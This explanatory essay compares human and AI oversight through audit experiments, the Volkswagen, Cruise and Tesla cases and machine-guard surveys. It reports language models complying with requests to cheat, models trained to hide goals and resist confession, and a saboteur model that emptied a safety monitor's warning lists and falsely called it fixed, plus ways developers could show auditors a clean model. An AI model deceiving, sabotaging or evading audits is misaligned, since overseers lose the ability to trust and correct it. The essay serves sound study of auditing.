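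The 975 people who acted as human agents could earn up to 50 cents for reporting what the writer wanted, but about half of them refused when told to cheat as much as possible. Without any added warnings, the language model Llama 3.3 obeyed 79% of such requests, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each obeyed 98%. The difference between people and models remained when the researchers secretly swapped the instructions, giving people those meant for machines and GPT-4 those meant for people.

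The researchers repeated the study with a task closer to ordinary life. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare their income, 35% of which went to the Red Cross as a tax. This time participants asked for slightly more dishonesty from machines than from human agents, intending machines to declare 82.9% of the income on average and human agents 85.0%. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, while the models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task.

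Köbis and colleagues also tested three warnings, placed either in the system's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request. One was a general reminder about honesty, one said that misreporting this task was dishonest, and one explicitly prohibited it. The explicit prohibition at the end of the user's request worked best. In the die-roll task, only this version stopped three of the four models from cheating most of the time. This result is discouraging because a user who wants to cheat has no reason to add such a warning, and a developer can't write a separate prohibition for every possible task.

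The researchers ran these comparisons in January 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to what current models do. The result for people may hold for longer, but it comes from online participants playing for cents, with no inspector and no penalty. Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that it made them behave better in a game where a group has to cooperate to avoid a shared loss. The same paper cites an experiment in which people cheated about three times as much when they were dealing with a machine instead of a person. The machine was the one being cheated in that experiment, so it doesn't show whether people cheat more when a machine acts for them.

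The findings suggest adding the manager's guilt to the inspection game. Suppose the warehouse manager gains 10 from switching off the speed limit but would give up 5 to avoid feeling guilty about it. The net gain is 5, so with a penalty of 40, any inspection rate above 12.5% deters the manager. If the manager can instead tell an AI system to maximise deliveries and leave the details to it, the guilt may disappear. The overseer would then have to inspect more than 25% of the time, with the same profit and penalty as before.

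A human subordinate who refuses the manager's request may tell somebody about it. An AI system that complies removes this witness, although Köbis and colleagues point out that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence. A written rule to report a 6 for every 3 would be clear proof of intent, but a dial set to "maximize profit" would give an investigator much less evidence of it.

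## Experiments on whether auditors find the violation

Auditors are useful to the public only if they find violations and report them. Economists used pollution audits in India to test whether auditors report what they could find. AI researchers secretly altered language models and asked auditors what was wrong with them, to test whether the auditors could find a violation.

### When the plant pays its auditor

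In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants likely to pollute heavily have had to submit an environmental audit every year since 1996. Each plant picks and pays its own audit firm. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and send their report to the plant and the state regulator. On paper, a firm can lose its certification for a false report, and a plant that submits no audit can lose its water and electricity.

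Regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable, as Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) explain in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. A plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Taking and analysing all the samples at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so auditors who charged so little probably skipped some.

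Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment. It covered all 473 plants that needed this kind of audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They left 240 plants under the old system and, for 233 others chosen at random, changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
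- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

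Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system without warning the auditors, which showed how honestly those auditors ordinarily reported.

### What the auditors reported, and what the plants did

Auditors under the old system reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, most of them only just. The colleges found that 59% were over it. Across eight pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The four changes cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

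The same figures give a rough idea of how many violations reached the regulator. Under the old system, about 44% of the colleges' readings were over the limit, compared with 16% of the auditors', so the auditors reported roughly one violation in three. Under the new system, the shares were about 39% and 33%, or roughly six in seven. (This ignores any cases where an auditor wrongly reported a clean plant as dirty.)

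Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new system than at one under the old system. Better auditors therefore can't explain the improvement, since these firms were already able to report honestly under the old system.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. Their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audit visits. This estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves it, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance.

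Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because of how the regulator punished violations. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where the reading was over ten times the limit. In terms of the inspection game, the reform made violations more likely to be caught, but the penalty for a small one stayed close to zero, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

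### Four changes in one package

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, and they doubt that some would work alone. An auditor who receives a higher fee but no back-checks can keep the money without doing better audits. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with back-checks. And if the fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling, a randomly assigned auditor still has a reason to skip it.

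Two comparisons hint at the effects of individual parts of the reform. Reported pollution at plants in the new system fell during the first year, then jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses made auditors more honest. Under the old system, auditors also reported more accurately after one of their clients had received a surprise back-check. But the researchers did not randomise either comparison, so something else may have changed at the same time. A government that copied only the central payment, for example, would be adopting a reform that nobody tested on its own in Gujarat.

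Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the package cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They warn that the results might fade over a longer period, for instance if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

### A hidden goal in a language model

The Gujarat auditors knew which pollutants to measure and where, but someone auditing an AI model may not know what kind of fault to look for. Researchers study this problem with auditing games, in which one team plants a fault in a model and other people try to identify it without being told what it is.

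Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in 2025 and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. To plant the fault, they first trained a chatbot on made-up documents about 52 biases of reward models, which are AI models that score a chatbot's answers during training as a stand-in for human judgment. One such bias was giving higher scores to answers that recommend films. They then trained the chatbot to exploit these biases and to hide that it was doing so. It aimed for a high score even when this made its answers worse, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong.

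Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that four teams of people investigated the model and three found its hidden goal. People can take such a test only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Trenton Bricken and colleagues (2025) therefore gave it to an AI investigator, which they could run many times. It found the goal in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first idea. When the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. They had also used this test while developing the investigator, so these figures may overstate how well it works.

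The most useful tools were a search through the model's training data and interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. An outside auditor may not have access to either. Searching the training data is also unusually effective in this game, because the data include documents that describe the biases the model exploits. A developer with something to hide would have good reason to withhold those documents.

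With less access, auditors seem to do much worse. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the altered model from an openly available one and tried to expose its goal through prompts alone. This worked well until they trained the model to conceal the goal, after which it almost never did. Marks's team had some success with two of the same methods on the original model, which revealed relevant information in about 1% and 11% of samples. An outside auditor's success therefore depends on how thoroughly the model was trained to conceal its goal. In a separate game that Jordan Taylor and colleagues ran in 2025, auditors without access to the models' internals could not identify which models were deliberately underperforming on tests.

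### Fifty-six altered models

Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 altered models for *AuditBench*, because testing auditors on a single model can't show how well they do in general. Each is a copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, in which the researchers planted one of 14 behaviours. Some copies subtly favour Russia's interests in discussions of policy, some invent citations on AI safety, and some give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treat everyone else normally.

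Each behaviour comes in four versions. The researchers taught the model the behaviour through either sample conversations or documents describing it, then trained the model not to admit to it, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

The auditor was again an AI investigator, based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every attempt with ten guesses. An attempt counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

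| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that makes the model write many continuations of varied texts | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus reports from a standard set of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tool worked mainly on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, perhaps because the tool has a model continue a text and those models had trained on texts about themselves. Averaged across all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest type of model and 22.2% with the hardest, which had learned from sample conversations and received the stronger training against confessing. With the hardest type, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about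 two percentage points.

Two of the tools in the table made the investigator perform worse. The "honesty" tool often led models to confess to faults they didn't have, and the investigator then wasted time on false leads. When the investigator had reports from automated tests, it asked the model only about a third as many questions. It also sometimes misread the right evidence. One model became steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the reports described this plainly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

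These success rates may be higher than real audits would achieve, because the investigator was allowed ten guesses and faults planted by narrow training may leave clearer traces than faults that arise gradually. But a more capable investigator would probably use the same tools better. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the investigator would wrongly flag a model that had none. False alarms matter a great deal when altered machines are rare, as the calculation with Calvin's 63 robots showed.

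A smaller experiment did include innocent models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic performs before it releases a model. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the work they did for the company and added two versions without this training. In one test conversation, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. It emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and said the service was fixed.

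An automated agent generated about 2,100 such conversations. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to judge which of the five models were saboteurs, and he got all five right. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for the other two models.

The agent's own summary and scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but that evidence was hard to notice among thousands of conversations in which all five models behaved somewhat oddly. Bowman found it by reading the most suspicious conversations himself. The researchers had not trained these saboteurs to hide, so the result shows that the audit works in an easy case. It is only weak evidence that the audit would catch a model that conceals what it is doing.

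### The will to report and the ability to find

The Gujarat experiment mainly measured auditors' willingness to report violations. The same firms reported violations at one plant and concealed them at another, depending on who had hired them and whether anyone would check their work. The AI experiments measured the ability to find violations, since nobody risked losing a client by finding the planted fault.

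A real audit depends on both finding faults and reporting them, and a weakness in either can make it useless. Suppose an auditor finds a hidden fault 36% of the time, as the AI investigator did through conversation, and reports one in three of the faults she finds, as the Gujarat auditors did under the old system. About 12% of faults would then reach the overseer. The best tool in *AuditBench* would raise this to about 20%, the Gujarat reforms to about 31%, and the two together to about 50%. These figures come from very different fields, so they illustrate how the two rates multiply and are not a prediction. With the numbers in the earlier inspection game, inspections could not deter an operator if fewer than one in four would expose a violation, so better tools alone, at about 20%, would not have been enough.

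Auditors' willingness to report violations and their ability to find them also affect each other. An auditor who doesn't intend to report violations has no reason to pay for measurements, and the low price of audit reports in Gujarat suggests that many auditors had stopped taking measurements.

Back-checks, in which a second team measures the same smoke, are harder to use for AI because a second auditor of a language model may miss the same hidden behaviour as the first. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which whoever hires the auditor secretly changes something and sees whether the auditor reports it. Auditing games already do this for research. A regulator could use them to check working auditors by occasionally giving them a model with a planted fault and linking their pay to whether they report it.

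Outside auditors may be less able to find a violation than the developer's own staff. The saboteurs in Treutlein and colleagues' experiment did most of their damage on Anthropic's own work, so it helped that the audit could imitate that work realistically, which an outsider would find harder. However, Bowman works for the company whose models he audits, which creates a conflict of interest. There is no sign that he would hold back a finding, but the experiment couldn't test this, because finding sabotage counted as a success there, whereas in a real audit it might delay a product. Laws that require an outside auditor remove only part of this conflict if the developer still chooses and pays the firm.

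### When the auditor gets the wrong machine

None of these experiments covers the case where a developer shows the auditor one system and uses another. Even Calvin knew during her three tests that the altered robot was among the 63 she was examining.

A plant in Gujarat could not send its auditor to a different factory. But it knew the audit dates in advance and could have run its filters properly for the day, though surprise back-checks made this less useful. The back-checkers sampled the same outlets as the auditors, so both would have missed any second, undeclared pipe. Some plants avoided the audit altogether. Around 30% submitted no report in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that these included especially dirty plants under the old system.

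In the AI experiments, the researchers always gave the auditor the model they had altered. If a developer instead gives the auditor a clean model and uses the altered one internally, a skilled and honest auditor will correctly report that the clean model is fine. Better tools would make that report more convincing without revealing the altered model.

To catch the switch, an overseer has to check that the audited model is the one in use. Checksums could show whether two copies of a model are identical, but someone independent would have to take one of them from the developer's working system. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) proposes ways to reveal hidden behaviour by comparing a fine-tuned model with a reference version, but the auditor would again need the fine-tuned model. An experiment on covert deployment would have to let the developer choose which model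 to hand over and measure how often the auditor noticed a switch.

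## Investigations and surveys of vehicles and factory machines

A developer can mislead an auditor with a single machine that behaves differently when it is being tested. Between 2009 and 2015, the Volkswagen group sold about 585,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that recognised an official emissions test. The cars met the legal limit during the test, but on the road they sometimes emitted 35 times as much.

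Volkswagen admitted this in 2017, in a statement of facts attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*. The statement is strong evidence because the company accepted it as true and promised not to contradict it in any proceeding. But the company and prosecutors negotiated the text. It refers to the main figures as "Supervisor A" to "Supervisor F", all below the management board, and omits some of what the prosecutors knew. It shows that senior engineers were involved but doesn't establish whether anyone above them was.

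### Why certification missed Volkswagen's software

A carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a new model in the United States, and California's Air Resources Board issues its own. Both agencies limit nitrogen oxides, a group of pollutants in exhaust gas. The EPA phased in a much stricter limit, which applied in full from the 2007 model year. Selling diesels in America was important to Volkswagen, but the supervisors in charge of its new engine realised they couldn't build one that would both meet the limit and attract enough buyers.

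Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, had a more modest reason to cheat with its larger engine. Cars with this engine inject a fluid into the exhaust to reduce nitrogen oxides. Because the cars used less of it on the road, Audi could fit a smaller tank, which left more room for luggage, and owners could drive further between services.

To get a certificate, the manufacturer had to submit test results and a description of every device that could change how the emission controls worked. Neither requirement exposed the software. The test followed a published sequence of driving on rollers in a laboratory, so Volkswagen's engineers knew in advance how the cars would be driven. The cars were clean during the test, so the results were accurate for those conditions. The regulators relied on the applicant to describe the devices honestly, and Volkswagen employees explained the emission controls to them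 in detail but left out the software.

The regulators reviewed an application for every model year, so in terms of the inspection game, they always inspected. But the test had almost no chance of catching this violation, so more tests of the same sort would not have helped.

### Who knew at Volkswagen

In the autumn of 2006, some of Volkswagen's own engineers told Supervisor B, who ran engine development for the Volkswagen brand, that they objected to the software. At a meeting in November, he decided to go ahead with the project and told those present, in effect, not to get caught. After another argument in October 2007, his successor also approved it. Volkswagen's engineers raised their objections only with people who wanted the cars on sale, while the staff at Hyper Base kept their complaints about the robots to themselves.

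Around 2012, parts began to fail in some customers' cars that had the software. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on ordinary roads, which put more strain on the exhaust system than it could withstand for long. They explained this to two more supervisors, one of them responsible for product safety. Both told the engineers to destroy the document they had used to explain the software.

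A breakdown that might have exposed the secret led Volkswagen to improve the software's ability to recognise a test. The company installed the new version in customers' cars during maintenance, and told regulators and customers that the update would make the cars better.

### The road test and the answers to regulators

In March 2014, some Volkswagen employees learned the results of a study by West Virginia University for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. The researchers had measured emissions from three cars on the road. Two were Volkswagen diesels, which emitted up to about 40 times the limit for the official test.

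The researchers didn't need to know about the software to get this result. They measured the cars in ordinary driving, where the software had no test to recognise. But their measurements only revealed a gap between the road and the laboratory, and a faulty part might have explained it. Volkswagen's employees took advantage of this ambiguity for almost 18 months:

- April 2014: An internal task force presented the study to the supervisor for product safety. The presentation covered the fines that Volkswagen might face for each vehicle if regulators discovered the software.
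- October 2014: Employees told California's regulator that driving patterns and technical problems explained the gap.
- Until mid-2015: The company kept offering repairs and explanations that left out the real cause. The regulators ran more tests of their own, asked more specific questions and eventually threatened not to certify the 2016 models.
- 18 August 2015: Supervisors approved a script for the next day's meeting in California. The script kept the software secret, and its purpose was to get the 2016 models approved.
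- 19 August 2015: One employee ignored the instructions and told the regulator that some cars treated their emissions differently on the road and in the laboratory.
- 3 September 2015: Supervisor D admitted that the cars contained illegal software, while giving the false impression that he had only just found out.
- 18 September 2015: The EPA made the violation public.

The disclosure therefore came about six years after the first sales, and regulators spent the last year and a half of that time getting from a suspicious measurement to an admission. The prospect of fines doesn't seem to have persuaded anyone to confess, since the task force had described the fines in April 2014 and the supervisors still chose concealment. The threat to withhold certificates probably put more pressure on them, because withholding the certificates would have stopped sales at once. Even so, the first admission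 came from an employee who disobeyed his superiors.

The same threat failed against Audi. In January 2015, California's regulator refused to approve the 2016 models with the larger engine until Audi confirmed that they did not have the same problem. Audi employees falsely assured the regulator of this on 24 March, and it approved the cars the next day without checking the claim on the road. Audi admitted in November that the cars contained undisclosed devices, and conceded under questioning that one of the devices was illegal.

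While Volkswagen prepared its first admission, its American lawyers drafted an order to preserve documents. Some employees in Germany destroyed files before the order reached them. The company later recovered many of these files and itself reported the destruction.

### What Volkswagen paid

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the company agreed to a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion, together about $7,400 for each car. Volkswagen had already committed about $11 billion to compensate owners and reduce pollution. The recommended criminal fine under the sentencing guidelines was at least $17 billion, but prosecutors took 20% off for cooperation and then credited the $11 billion. The court accepted the agreement, according to the department's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy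 to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*.

The company also accepted three years of probation and an independent monitor. By the time it signed, it had dismissed six people and suspended eight. The Associated Press's *Volkswagen pleads guilty in US diesel emissions scandal* (2017) reported that seven employees faced criminal charges. The people who approved the software in 2006 could not have thought penalties on this scale were likely, because the official test was almost certain to miss the software.

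### Cruise: leaving the worst part out of a report

Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, misled a regulator about what one of its cars had done. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman who was crossing against a red light and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. Prosecutors said the car ran over her and stopped, then dragged her more than 20 feet (about six metres) as it tried to pull over, because it had not detected that she was underneath (Local News Matters, 2024).

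The car made the injury worse by pulling over after the collision. Pulling over is usually sensible, but the car had misjudged the situation. An overseer would most want to know about this error, because any car running the same software could repeat it.

Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, but its report left out the dragging. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, prosecutors charged the company with providing a false record in order to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. The charge requires intent, so somebody at Cruise must have known that the report was misleading. Cruise's gain can only be inferred, but a driverless-taxi company needs permits to operate, and the crash looked much less damaging without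 the dragging because another driver had hit the pedestrian first.

California acted sooner than the federal government. Its Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October 2023, 22 days after the crash. The department said that Cruise had not shown it footage of the dragging at their first meeting and that it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown officials the full video. In 2024 the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for driverless passenger services, fined Cruise $112,500 for withholding information.

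The federal penalties came about a year after the crash. *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024) notes that NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million in September 2024 for incomplete reports. In November, Cruise admitted submitting a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. Claims Journal (2024) describes this as a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, meaning prosecutors will not pursue the charge if the company keeps to the terms. The terms include annual reports to the US Attorney's office, according to Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*. Officials gave Cruise credit for promptly investigating itself and offering to cooperate.

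Losing its permits was probably a much heavier penalty for Cruise than $2 million in federal fines. In the Volkswagen case, too, a regulator's power to stop sales seems to have mattered more than the prospect of a fine.

Cruise's deception is relevant here because approvals rely on incident reports. A regulator that approves a car before anyone knows how it behaves in rare situations can correct a mistake only if the operator reports those situations truthfully. The case does not strictly count as covert deployment, because nobody has shown that Cruise had weakened a safety rule or lacked an approval when the crash happened.

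### Tesla: a setting that relaxed the prompts

Tesla's Autopilot can keep a car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead, but the driver has to supervise it. Autopilot checks for this supervision by prompting the driver to apply a little force to the steering wheel. On 26 July 2023, NHTSA (2023) wrote to Tesla that it had recently become aware of a setting that let drivers use Autopilot for extended periods without these prompts. An outside researcher discovered the setting and named it "Elon mode", according to CleanTechnica (2023).

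NHTSA had been investigating Autopilot since August 2021, and in June 2022 it widened the investigation to examine how the system kept drivers engaged. A setting that relaxed this safeguard was clearly relevant, but NHTSA did not accuse Tesla of hiding it in the letter. Engineers may have an ordinary reason to switch off prompts in a test car, and NHTSA was asking whether the setting had also been used beyond test cars.

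Tesla had to answer under oath by 25 August. The agency wanted to know:

- when Tesla had introduced the setting in its engineers' cars and in customers' cars
- how many cars of each type had it, and in how many it was switched on
- why Tesla had installed it in customers' cars at all
- what Tesla had learned from driving with it, and whether any crashes or near misses had occurred

These questions covered most of what an overseer needs to find out in a suspected case, including what the operator gained and how long disclosure took. NHTSA evidently still did not know the answers two years into its investigation. Failing to answer could cost Tesla $26,315 a day, up to about $132 million, and anyone who falsified information could face up to 15 years in prison.

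The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla ordered by regulators to address new issue over Autopilot* (2023) reported that NHTSA posted the letter on its website on 29 August. NHTSA worried that more drivers would try to switch the setting on now that the public knew about it. Disclosure can therefore lead more people to switch off a safety rule when doing so is easy, though here the researcher had already made the setting public.

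The wider investigation led to a recall. NHTSA began meeting with Tesla about its concerns on 16 October 2023, according to the agency's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). On 12 December, Tesla filed a recall of every model equipped with any version of Autopilot, more than two million vehicles. Tesla accepted in its filing that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. NHTSA had reached the same conclusion about Autopilot, which needs constant human supervision, by the time it closed the investigation in April 2024. The agency had also identified at least 13 fatal crashes during the investigation.

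The recall dealt with weak driver monitoring in general. It was not a finding that Tesla had concealed the setting, and it was unrelated to the 2026 Tesla lawsuit.

NHTSA immediately opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Carrier Management (2024) reported that the agency's reasons included crashes in cars with the updated software and its preliminary tests. In the notice that Electrek (2024) quotes, NHTSA also said that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part.

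### How often people bypass machine guards

We can't judge how common this behaviour is from three well-known cases. For factory machines, the best available figures come from Germany, where employers' accident insurers run their own safety inspections. The insurers suspected that workers were deliberately disabling guards, locks and switches, but their accident statistics did not record such tampering.

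Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues tried to find out how often people bypassed protective devices on machines, and why. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006) describes their questionnaire for safety experts and a closer investigation of about 200 machines. People often cite the study for the claim that 37% of protective devices in German metalworking had been bypassed. The figure is roughly right, but it comes from averaging opinions rather than counting devices.

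The number comes from a general questionnaire that 940 people answered in 2004, according to the full report published by DGUV, the insurers' umbrella organisation. About 65% were inspectors or workplace safety specialists, and the rest were operations or management staff attending training courses. On average, the respondents estimated that just under 37% of protective devices were bypassed permanently or temporarily. The safety specialists employed by companies estimated just under a third.

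The wording of the question adds some uncertainty. In DGUV's copy of the questionnaire, the question is what percentage of protective devices on machines are bypassed "in your opinion", and it isn't limited to the respondent's own workplace. Some people may have described their own factory and others their impression of the whole industry.

The insurers have carried out one newer survey, between 2020 and 2022. DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen* ("Current figures on tampering"), published in 2024, gives the results:

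| | 2006 study | 2020–2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 940, mainly from metalworking | 839, from all industries |
| What they estimated | Share of protective devices bypassed | Share of machines with bypassed devices |
| Average estimate | Just under 37% | 27.2% |
| Of which permanent | Not given separately | 10% |
| Tolerance by managers | Estimated in about a third of companies | 50.8% knew of a case that a superior knew about |

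The two percentages measure different things, because one machine can have several protective devices, so the difference between them does not mean that bypassing has fallen by ten points. The new survey also covers more industries, although the estimate for wood and metal companies alone was only slightly higher, at 29.6%. Most respondents (57.3%) did think bypassing had become less common over the previous ten years, while 18.5% thought it had increased.

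DGUV's newer publication also states that the 2006 study proved that more than a third of protective devices had been bypassed. "Proved" is too strong, because the figure is an average of opinions. Otto (2022), summarizing the new survey in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, calls the 2006 study the only systematic investigation of the subject so far.

### Production pressure and awkward design

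Respondents to the 2006 questionnaire also gave reasons why people bypass protective devices. Of these reasons, 22% were about saving time, 14% about time or performance pressure and 7% about raising production, for a total of 43%. Convenience was the second most common single reason, and respondents cited the poor ergonomics of the machine or its protective device in 177 answers.

For the second part of the study, inspectors on routine visits filled in a detailed questionnaire about the machine whenever they found a bypassed device or an employee pointed one out, which produced 202 cases. More than half of the machines dated from 1995 or later, so old equipment was not the main problem. The most common complaint about the protective devices was that they blocked the view of the work. Where people had bypassed a device to set up the machine or run it automatically, about 30% to 40% of the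 machines offered no safe way to do the job with the device in place.

Given this last figure, the worker deserves less of the blame. If nobody can clear a jammed machine without disabling a guard, the designer has more or less ensured that somebody will disable the guard. The newer survey supports this, since 63.3% of respondents named finding and fixing faults as a task for which people most often bypass devices. But design can't explain everything, because in 69% of the cases where people had bypassed a device for a particular task, they left it bypassed during automatic operation.

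Managers often knew about the bypassing. In the 202 cases, almost 60% of the companies tolerated it, and in about 14% the machine operators said that it was expected of them. In 19 cases, the manufacturer's service staff had shown people that the device could be bypassed. Unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers hid from everyone outside the company, the bypassing of guards seems to be widely known in many factories, though an outside inspector might not know about it.

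The people working at these machines also saw less danger in the bypassed device than the inspectors did, rating it 2.53 on average, compared with the inspectors' 4.23, on a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high). Apfeld and colleagues attribute this to experience, because someone who has worked at a bypassed machine many times without an accident comes to believe it is safe. This is close to Vaughan's normalization of deviance. The workers' confidence may have been misplaced, since 27 accidents and 13 near misses had occurred at the 202 machines, though the bypassing was not necessarily the only cause.

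In the newer survey, respondents from companies where a superior had tolerated bypassing estimated that 33% of machines were affected, compared with 22.9% at other companies. They were also about twice as likely to report an accident caused by bypassing (36.8% against 17.9%). Otto concludes that managers are the best protection until every workplace has guards that are easy to use and hard to bypass. He may well be right, but the survey can't establish this. Safety specialists who pay closer attention will notice more bypassed machines, more accidents and more managers who tolerate bypassing, so these reports could be correlated even if managers had no influence.

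### What the known cases leave out

Investigators can describe only the cases that somebody discovered, and these are unlikely to be typical. As an invented example, suppose that companies secretly alter 100 machines, and 20 of the alterations lead to a visible accident. Investigators uncover half of those 20, because an accident brings police, lawyers and journalists, but only 5% of the other 80. The public then learns of 14 cases, and 10 of them (71%) involve an accident, although the true share is 20%. Someone who studied only the known cases would greatly overestimate how often a secret alteration ends in an accident and underestimate how many alterations there are.

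Data on how long secrets last before they are discovered have a similar bias. Volkswagen kept its secret for about six years, but a list of discovered cases leaves out those that are still hidden, so its average will tend to be too short, especially for recent years.

None of these cases began with a routine inspection. University researchers exposed the gap in Volkswagen's emissions, an independent researcher found Tesla's setting, and Cruise's omission followed a crash on a city street. Similar cases would be much less likely to reach the public when outsiders can't buy the machine and measure it themselves, as with a robot behind a factory fence or an AI model that a company uses internally.

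Surveys can capture undiscovered cases, but they depend on what people know and are willing to admit. The German surveys made it easier to be candid by promising anonymity or asking about other people's behaviour, but they did less to address gaps in what people knew. Apfeld and colleagues warn that obvious bypassing may be over-represented among their 202 machines compared with changes in software, which an inspector can't see. The newer survey recruited people through trade fairs, seminars, specialist magazines and social media, so it probably attracted those who already considered bypassing a serious problem, which could make its estimates too high. Neither survey focused on robots. The machines in the 2006 study were mainly presses, machining centres and computer-controlled lathes and milling machines.

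Apfeld and colleagues acknowledged that inspecting the machines themselves would be ideal. They rejected a full count because the metalworking insurers alone covered about 133,000 companies, and because inspectors would have to find the machines in their normal condition. Finding them that way would be a serious problem, since respondents thought that people could quickly undo about 90% of the bypassing. But a random sample could replace a full count. If around 30% of machines had bypassed guards, unannounced checks of about 320 randomly chosen machines would normally give an estimate within five percentage points of the true share. The sample would have to be somewhat larger if it included several machines from the same factory. Inspectors had already examined 202 machines for the 2006 study, but they had chosen them because somebody had bypassed a guard.

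## Reported cases at AI and robotics companies

Volkswagen and Cruise both eventually admitted to prosecutors what they had done. There is less evidence about AI and robotics companies, and it comes mostly from lawsuits, sworn testimony, internal emails and the companies' own explanations. Microsoft and xAI have each admitted a lapse. In the other cases, the accusers are former employees, a campaign group and a state government. None of the cases is based on an official finding.

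Some of the cases fit the four acts of covert deployment only loosely:

| Case | Closest act | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India | Deploying without a required approval | Admitted by Microsoft |
| An OpenAI model said to have permission to skip review | Misreporting inside the company | Alleged under oath |
| Changes to the instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok | Altering a rule | Admitted by xAI, which blamed individual employees |
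| xAI's figures for Grok Code 1 | Misreporting | Alleged in a lawsuit |
| Figure AI's safety plan | Misreporting to investors | Alleged in a lawsuit, denied by Figure |
| Supervision of Tesla's test cars | Switching a rule off in use | Alleged in a lawsuit |
| OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex | Deploying without required safeguards | Facts public, meaning of the rule disputed |
| OpenAI's assurances about its testing | Misreporting | Alleged by California, disputed by OpenAI |

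### Testing GPT-4 in India

In 2022, Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 model in its Bing search engine. Some people in India used it without knowing, before OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public in March 2023. The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before release, but the board had not reviewed this version.

Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarizes an investigation that Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published in *The New Yorker* in April 2026, after more than 100 interviews. They report that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without users' knowledge, against OpenAI's advice and without clearance. Tasha McCauley, who sat on OpenAI's board, heard about the test only informally.

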